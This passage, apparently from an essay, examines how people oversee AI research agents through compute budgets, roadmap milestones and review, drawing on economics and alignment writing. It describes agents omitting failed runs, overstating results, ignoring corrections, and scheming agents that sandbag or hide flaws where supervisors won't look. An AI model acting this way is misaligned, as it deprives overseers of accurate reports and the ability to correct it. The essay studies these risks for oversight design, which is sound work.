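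By this reasoning, agents' research calls for small stages, because it leaves behind only files and the agent has read logs that its supervisor hasn't. But Gompers' results show how investors protect their money, not whether closer monitoring leads to better research. An investor can do well by ending funding for weak companies early, even if this occasionally stops one that would have succeeded slowly. A team looking for one unusual result might, with the same approach, stop the work that would have produced it.

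Stages also work only if the money can really run out. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the situation in socialist economies, where the state never closed firms that made losses. Because these firms could count on survival, they barely responded to prices and kept demanding more, which led to general shortages, according to an account by the economist Gérard Roland quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021). *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) notes that economists also apply the concept to market economies, and compares it with other problems of keeping a commitment over time.

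The commitment is hard to keep because each extension can make sense on its own. Suppose a line of research will produce a result worth 30 GPU-days of compute. The agent asks for 20 GPU-days, uses them up and reports that it needs another 20. A sensible supervisor would not have approved 40 at the start, but once the first 20 are spent, using 20 more to get a result worth 30 is better than getting nothing. The supervisor therefore grants the request, and the program loses 10 GPU-days overall. If the agent, or the person who wrote its proposal, expects this, they have little reason to estimate the total compute needed honestly at the start.

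Maskin describes an argument he made with Mathias Dewatripont that centralized credit softens budgets by making it easier to refinance projects that should never have received money. A laboratory that allocates all its compute from one pool of chips is centralized in this sense. It could give each program a separate pool, so that extra compute for one line of work has to come from another line in the same program. The supervisor would then see what the extra 20 GPU-days would displace. She could also require a forecast of total compute use at the start and consider any overrun when the same agent or team next proposes something.

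A budget that can never be extended would also be a mistake, since some research turns out to be worth more than anyone expected. The team can decide in advance which evidence would justify an extension. An agent's claim that it is nearly finished shouldn't be enough, because it can make that claim after every stage.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

Restricting one line of work can shift computing to others. On August 7, 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, meaning a dangerous level of skill at attacking computer systems. OpenAI therefore required researchers to run it only in higher-security environments. The company's data show that in the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the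 fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing in the workloads OpenAI analyzed. For every 100 GPUs originally in use, Astra-class use fell by about 15 and use by other models rose by about 13, so the total fell by only about 2. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving some of their work to other models, which also fits what the researchers told colleagues. OpenAI's explanation is that computing remains valuable and flexible when new controls arrive, so people find other uses for it.

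How well the restriction worked depends on its purpose. If OpenAI wanted less work on Astra outside its most secure environments, the other models' growth doesn't mean the restriction failed. If the goal was to slow the company's research as a whole, the restriction would have largely failed by this measure, because that goal also required a cap on total computing. If leaders want the freed computing to go to safety research, they have to assign it there, because researchers will otherwise use it for whatever was next on their lists.

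The data cover only reinforcement learning at one company over one week. There was no comparison group, so some of the growth in other models might have happened anyway. Astra's use was also unusual before the further fall, because most of its computing between July 20 and August 6 went into testing safety and security improvements. OpenAI's figures show that computing moved to other models, but OpenAI doesn't report what those models' runs were studying, so it is unclear how much of the delayed research moved too.

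A later decision by Anthropic led to a partial shift of the same kind. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pre-training its next model, the long first stage of training, until at least January 2027. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected it to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all. Anthropic also reassigned some of the people this freed. It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and was in the process of moving more than 100 other employees.

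### The promise of 20%

The best-known attempt to reserve computing for a purpose came in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that about six people familiar with the team's work all told him it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment.

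OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" computing between budgets. According to Kahn's sources, the company's leaders routinely rejected the team's flex requests. The sources believed that Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing. They also believed he had stopped directing the team's work months before he left the company. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing, on the oldest hardware.

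The promise had a number and a deadline but lacked most of what an acceptance criterion needs. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years without breaking the promise. The promise also didn't name anyone outside the company who would check whether OpenAI kept it.

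OpenAI also became less clear about who would receive the computing. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* (2024) reports that in August 2024 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing to safety efforts "across the entire company". He presented this as the promise made in July 2023. But a company-wide total can include tests and safeguards for current products, not just one team's research on future systems.

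Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the reserve would have covered only a small share of its computing by 2026, because the promise was for 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing triples every year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, it would be 27 times as large after three years, and 20% of the original amount would be about 0.7% of the new total. To keep up with a laboratory's growth, a reserve has to be a share of its current computing power.

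Current figures are scarce and measure different things. Anthropic has proposed how computing is allocated as one of three public measures of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's first estimate, that safety work used about 6% of the computing for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026. The estimate measures computing used that week, not computing reserved for safety work, and it depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work.

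OpenAI's 20% figure from August 2026 is unrelated to the old promise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports how much computing is added by new systems that watch models for unsafe behavior. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% comes on top of the computing used to run the monitored models and varies with the workload. If those models use 100 GPU-hours, monitoring adds about 20. None of this is set aside for alignment research, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a current figure for that.

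### What a budget doesn't control

A budget controls how much work agents do and on which line of research, but not what they conclude. The unfair comparison in the near-duplicates project used as many GPU-hours as a fair one would have, so a limit on GPU-hours could not have exposed it.

Budgets do little to limit cheap experiments. Anthropic's agents produced their striking result on weak-to-strong supervision for about $18,000, which would hardly need special approval in a company that spends billions on computing. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one training run took about half an hour on a single chip, so 2,000 GPU-hours would allow about 4,000 such runs. Reading them at an hour each would take a person two years of full-time work. A budget that looks tight in GPU-hours can therefore allow thousands of decisions that nobody reviews. A separate limit on the number of experiments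 would help, although an agent could respond by doing more in each one.

Agents that choose their own experiments can also move resources within a budget, much as OpenAI's researchers did when Astra became harder to use. If the near-duplicates agent has 2,000 GPU-hours, it can switch to studying short pages and use 1,500 of those hours on them without exceeding any limit. The researcher could set a separate limit for each line of research, such as 1,600 GPU-hours for duplicates and 400 for everything else. The scheduling software would then have to match each job to its line, which is easiest if the agent labels its jobs.

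The agent could label the short-page filter as work on duplicates and believe it was right, since very short pages do make the similarity measure unreliable. Software can't determine whether the label is correct from a count of GPU-hours. The researcher would have to check some of the labels herself, starting with the jobs that used the most GPU-hours. At three minutes each, she could check 20 in an hour.

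## Who decides what no human reviews

After an hour of checking labels, the researcher in the near-duplicates project knows what 20 jobs were for. She also has the right to overrule the agent on the others, but she has no grounds to, because she hasn't looked at them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In companies, people often have one without the other. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals. People who review only the direction of a research program keep all the formal authority over it, but how much real authority they keep is disputed.

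### Good results without control

In a simplified version of Aghion and Tirole's model, a supervisor and an agent look for the best of several research proposals. The supervisor finds it herself with probability *E*, and then chooses it whatever the agent says. Otherwise she approves the agent's proposal, if it has one. The agent finds the proposal it prefers with probability *e*, and that proposal is also the best one for her with probability α. If it isn't, she gets nothing. She also gets nothing if neither of them finds a proposal. On average, she receives this share of the best outcome:

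*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α

Suppose she knows enough to choose in 10% of cases (*E* = 0.1), the agent knows enough in 90% (*e* = 0.9), and their interests agree 90% of the time (α = 0.9). Her share is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.83, but the agent's proposal decides (1 − *E*)*e*, or 81%, of cases. The table varies *E* and α and keeps *e* at 0.9.

| Supervisor knows (*E*) | Interests agree (α) | Share of the best outcome | Cases the agent's proposal decides |
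|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 81% |

A supervisor who never knows anything still gets 81% of the best outcome if the agent's preferences usually match hers, so good results are weak evidence that she is in control. In the last two rows, the agent decides as many cases as in the second row, but the results are much worse. She approves the same number of proposals in all three rows, so that number doesn't show how well the agent serves her.

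In a company, α falls when a subordinate prefers a project that is easier or better for his career. It also falls when a research agent misreads its brief.

Aghion and Tirole also explain why a company might accept this loss of control. Subordinates look harder for good projects if they expect their superior to leave them alone, and an overloaded superior has little choice but to do so. In the model, the best-run firm always gives its managers somewhat too much to supervise. This argument is much weaker for AI research agents, which presumably don't stop trying when people keep overruling them, so a laboratory gains little from overloading its supervisors.

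The simplified model also treats a bad proposal as merely worthless. Suppose instead that it costs the supervisor *L* times what the best proposal would gain her. Approving a proposal she hasn't examined is then worthwhile only if

α > (1 − α)*L*.

With α at 0.9, *L* has to be below 9. A wasted week of computing is usually well within that limit. A flaw that leads a company to release a dangerous model could be far beyond it, and then an agent that is right nine times out of ten isn't reliable enough for people to accept its work without review.

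### Two programs with one roadmap

Suppose a company wants its next model to stop hiding its mistakes when it reports on its own work. The roadmap requires a test for hidden mistakes by week 4 and, by week 8, a training method that brings the share of hidden mistakes below 2% on held-out tasks. The next model starts training in week 10. Two groups of agents work from this roadmap separately, and each makes thousands of choices, three of which turn out to matter.

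| Choice | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Keeps task records of every length | Drops records over 20,000 words, because they slow down training |
| Negative results | Reports three runs in which the method failed on long tasks | Blames the same three failures on a wrong setting and leaves them out of the summary |
| Grader used in training | Compares the model's report with a log of what it did | Reads only the report and judges whether it sounds candid |

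The held-out tasks are all short. The model hides 1.4% of its mistakes on them after program A's training and 1.3% after program B's. Both programs meet the milestone, and the supervisor might well choose B for its slightly better score.

On long tasks, the method from program A would leave the next model hiding 2% of its mistakes, and the method from program B would leave it hiding 12%. On a short task, a brief report can cover everything the model did, so a report that sounds candid usually is, but a long task leaves more room for omissions. If the model makes 10,000 mistakes a week on long tasks, people reading its reports will miss 1,200 of them with program B's method, compared with 200 with program A's. The company may then use this model for its next round of safety research, where supervisors rely on its reports to set the direction.

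Program B could have done this without bad intent. Each of its three choices has an ordinary explanation, and a tired graduate student might have made them all. The supervisor controlled the subject, the deadline and the threshold, but not whether the next model would hide 2% or 12% of its mistakes on long tasks.

### The case for correcting only the direction

Supporters of direction review would say that she should have put long tasks in the test, and that the problem was the milestone, not the arrangement. All large institutions work this way. A president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions, but few people conclude that elections don't matter.

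Good leaders also choose where to look closely. Aghion and Tirole cite the business historian Alfred Chandler on General Electric, which in the 1980s ran its long-established businesses mostly through budgets and bonuses. Headquarters was far more involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where performance was harder to measure. A research supervisor could likewise let agents speed up code on their own but read every grader herself. Reading the graders would probably have revealed the problem in program B.

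Supporters can add that many of the choices are interchangeable. The two programs also differed in their file formats, the order of their runs and many small settings, none of which affected the next model. Reading thousands of choices to find three is a poor use of her limited time. Critics can accept this and still ask how she would have known which three to read. Dropping long records looked like routine cleanup, as did the fifty-word rule in the near-duplicates project.

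The strongest argument for coarse correction is that people can reverse many errors once they notice them. Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, a subordinate can start a project without approval, and the superior can stop it later, but at a cost. She therefore steps in only when the loss from continuing is greater than the cost of stopping. This protects her from large errors without making her argue about small ones.

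But the later the supervisor changes course, the more work she has to redo. In week 9, she can switch from program B's method to program A's. After week 10, she has to repeat part of a training run. If the finished model has already written reports and training data for its successor, she also has to find and redo those. As flaws take more work to reverse, it makes sense for her to tolerate larger ones. Until someone notices a flaw, she can't reverse it, and in this case she will be relying on a model that hides its mistakes.

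### Work that results can't judge

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains why some research doesn't fit this picture. He distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow its claims or can look at the authors' reputation and the peer review, and most people combine the two approaches.

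The head of a laboratory can leave details to colleagues partly because she has good evidence that they are trying to do good research. Similar evidence about an AI agent is harder to get, so people have to judge the agent more by its output. This difference weakens the comparison between delegating to AI agents and delegating within institutions.

Carlsmith then sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

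- In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear measure has improved.
- In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data or predicts new results. He includes mathematics here because its methods of checking are strong.
- In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about it, at least until they have to rely on it.

Direction review works best for a program whose only goal is to improve a metric. It can work for normal science if someone examines the important experiments. Reviewers have the least evidence to judge by in conceptual research. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include threat models, overall strategies and safety cases, and he thinks humanity's record of settling such questions is fairly weak. A milestone can set a deadline for a safety case, but no held-out test will show whether the argument has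 missed a danger.

An agent can produce a bad safety case without being malicious. Carlsmith lists sycophancy, in which the agent plays to its evaluator's biases, along with reward hacking and "cluelessness", in which people can't tell what to think of the work. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which developers first confirm that their research agents aren't scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Under this definition, an agent that occasionally games its reward can still pass the check.

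Researchers can usually repeat a capabilities experiment spoiled by an error, losing only some time, but Carlsmith warns that they may not get another attempt if an error spoils the safety case for a dangerous system. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that developers can ultimately check capabilities research against revenue or chip production but can assess alignment only through fallible human judgment. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. This argument may be too pessimistic about empirical alignment research, where people can run experiments as in other sciences.

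A scheming agent would make matters much worse. It could sabotage research or hold back good ideas it could produce, which Carlsmith and others call sandbagging. Carlsmith compares the problem to checking an employee's code, where a review may be good enough to catch innocent bugs but not ones the employee is trying to hide. An innocent agent is about as likely to make a mistake in a file that the supervisor reads as in one she doesn't, but a scheming agent that knows her habits will put the flaw where she doesn't look.

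In the model, α then no longer has a single value. A supervisor who has read 200 of the agent's decisions and agreed with 198 learns little about the rest if the agent can tell which ones she won't read. Aghion and Tirole also find that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's is better off withholding information that would help her check his proposals. An agent that writes the summary for its own review can easily withhold such information.

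Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful. His main answer is to first automate empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate reasonably well, and have agents do a great deal of it. Much of that research would test ways of evaluating conceptual alignment research. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and test whether those people can do so with an AI's help. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help.

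Carlsmith would also study how agents carry good behavior from one kind of task to another. If an agent trained on easy problems behaves well on medium ones, which people can still check, this is some evidence about how it will behave on hard ones, which they can't. He acknowledges that the method fails for an agent that deliberately misleads its testers, so developers would need separate ways to detect or prevent scheming. They would also need time, and he considers running short of it an extremely serious risk.

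People can stay involved in all of this. Carlsmith reserves the term "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. Before then, agents could keep working while people evaluate the output as it appears and step in when they find a problem. This is much closer to continuous output review than to a monthly look at a roadmap. His plan therefore supports automating much of alignment research but gives little support to reviewing only its direction.

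### Who makes the decisions now

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions in which some 235,000 people used its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

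This looks like the division that direction review aims for, but people supervised these sessions much more closely. A typical session had about four prompts, each leading to around ten actions, whereas a research agent may take thousands of actions between two reviews. Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, in which people probably make an even smaller share of the decisions.

The percentages count every decision equally, which hides the ones that matter most. The choice in program B to drop long records would probably count as execution, as would choices of file names. A supervisor could therefore make all the planning decisions and still have no say in whether long records are dropped.

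People who knew more about their subject delegated more per instruction. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Novices' sessions reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

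These comparisons hold the kind of work and its estimated value constant, among other things. However, the classifier judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. If the pattern is real, knowledge helps people delegate, and a laboratory that lets its supervisors lose touch with the work will also find it harder to direct the agents.

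In Anthropic's next-step test, the best model won 64% of the comparisons where the researcher had chosen badly, but only about 20% of those where she had chosen well. If a share *w* of a researcher's choices are weak and the two rates apply generally, the model would win

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

of the time. It would win more than half of all comparisons only if over 68% of her choices were weak.

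Both rates depend on hindsight, because the judge, another Claude, knew how each session had turned out. A sensible experiment that happened to fail could count as a detour, and almost any alternative looks good next to a choice known to have gone badly. The 20% suggests that the judge didn't simply favor Claude, but in those cases the judge could see that the researcher's choice had worked. A fairer test would pick moments at random and carry out both the researcher's choice and Claude's suggestion. For now, the results support showing a researcher the model's suggestion before she commits, since neither of them knows in advance which moments are weak.

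Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, went further and let the agent choose the question. The paper separates three decisions: setting the research area, choosing a question within it, and selecting which results to report. In earlier demonstrations of automated research, people usually set the area and selected which results to show. In Fujimura's five final runs, a person set only the area, in one or two sentences, and the paper reports every run. The agents received no research advice after the start, but their instructions were over 7,000 words long and included a detailed procedure for finding a question.

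The choice of area seems to have had a large effect. In one run during development, the instructions limited the system to computer science, and none of its 15 candidate questions concerned a societal problem. For the next run, Fujimura removed the limit and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the 15 candidates concerned one. Other instructions changed as well, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it supports the view that a person can change a program's direction with very few words.

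Within the area, the agents' choices were surprisingly uniform. Four of the five final studies used the same kind of satellite data, although nobody had asked for it and no run had access to another. One draft also resembled program B. The agent claimed that satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands, but its own control runs with shuffled data had produced changes just as large. It had written a rule for this situation before seeing the results but didn't apply it in the draft's abstract. A separate AI reviewer with access to the records caught the omission without any person having to read the detail, and the agent withdrew the claim.

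### When directing is still controlling

A person who sets only the direction still controls a result if she knows enough to choose differently, if the agents change course when she does, and if someone can independently test the remaining detail or undo it. She always needs agents that accept redirection, because her knowledge is useless otherwise. Her knowledge matters most where nobody can test or undo the detail. She doesn't need to understand a script if a fresh test can settle whether it works, but if a flaw would be permanent and no test would reveal it, she has to read that part herself or accept that the agent decides.

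Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&amp;D Automation*, define oversight in a similar way, as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They call the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets the oversight gap. Automation could narrow this gap, for example because agents leave detailed logs, or widen it, because people who no longer do the work lose the knowledge they need to find errors. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, including these five:

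| Metric | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI supplied the options, or a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged | Researchers may understate the role of AI |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including reviewing AI output | Hours don't measure understanding |
| Tests of oversight | How often monitoring catches an AI that people have told to sabotage research | Doesn't show whether an AI would try this unprompted |
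| Subversion incidents | Real attempts to undermine research, with their severity and how people found them | Misses the attempts that nobody detects |
| Retrospectives on defects | The share of AI outputs with defects, when people found them, and how much review each output had received | People disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper |

These are only proposals, and companies may be reluctant to publish some of the figures. A survey of high-stakes decisions could reveal a company's strategy, and a count of defects could embarrass it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies could share some figures only with auditors or governments.

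Measuring whether a supervisor knows enough to choose differently is the hardest part. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but add that a subordinate may not propose what he expects his superior to reject. The count can also be the same for a supervisor who knows hardly anything and one who knows everything but has an excellent agent. In the simplified model, the supervisor overrules a proposal in *E* · *e* · (1 − α) of cases, which is 0.9% both when *E* is 0.1 and α is 0.9 and when *E* is 1 and α is 0.99.

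A team could separate these cases by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with the real ones. If the supervisor rejects two of 20 flawed proposals, *E* is probably around 0.1, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.32. Someone other than the supervisor has to write the flawed proposals, and they have to be as plausible as the agent's own. The team should also repeat the test, because knowledge fades. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

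To test whether an agent can be redirected, the supervisor can change its direction at unannounced times and measure how much compute still goes to the old work a day later. She should explicitly withdraw the old goal, because Arcadia's agents kept following their original instruction despite later corrections. The agents in Fujimura's study at least partly adopted all 40 of the reviewer's findings, but revising a paper is much easier than abandoning a goal. A scheming agent might also obey every small correction and resist only the one that matters, so passing these tests is necessary but doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept an important correction.

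A team can test whether the remaining detail matters by changing it. It could pick 20 of the agent's choices at random, reverse each one and see whether the conclusion still holds. If it holds all 20 times, up to 14% of the choices could still affect the conclusion, at 95% confidence. As with audits, random selection would probably miss the three choices in program B. Running a second program with the same roadmap would be more informative, provided the team compares the two on tasks that neither used and that resemble the model's real work. This doubles the research budget, so it makes sense mainly for results that will shape the next model.

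Whether people can undo an error depends on when they find it. The retrospectives would show how long defects usually go unnoticed, and the team could compare this with the time until someone relies on the result. If half of the serious defects go unnoticed for more than eight weeks and the next model starts training after six, at least half of them will be found too late. Faster agents make this worse because the next model starts training sooner, and they also increase the time that reviews take.

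The team can respond by requiring approval before each step it can't undo. Chan and colleagues also propose lists of actions that agents may take with and without human approval, which would make such rules visible to outsiders. But these lists describe only formal authority, and the people who hold it may approve recommendations without scrutinizing them. If the people who approve training runs have accepted every recommendation for a year, the team should test them with a few flawed recommendations before treating their approval as a safeguard.
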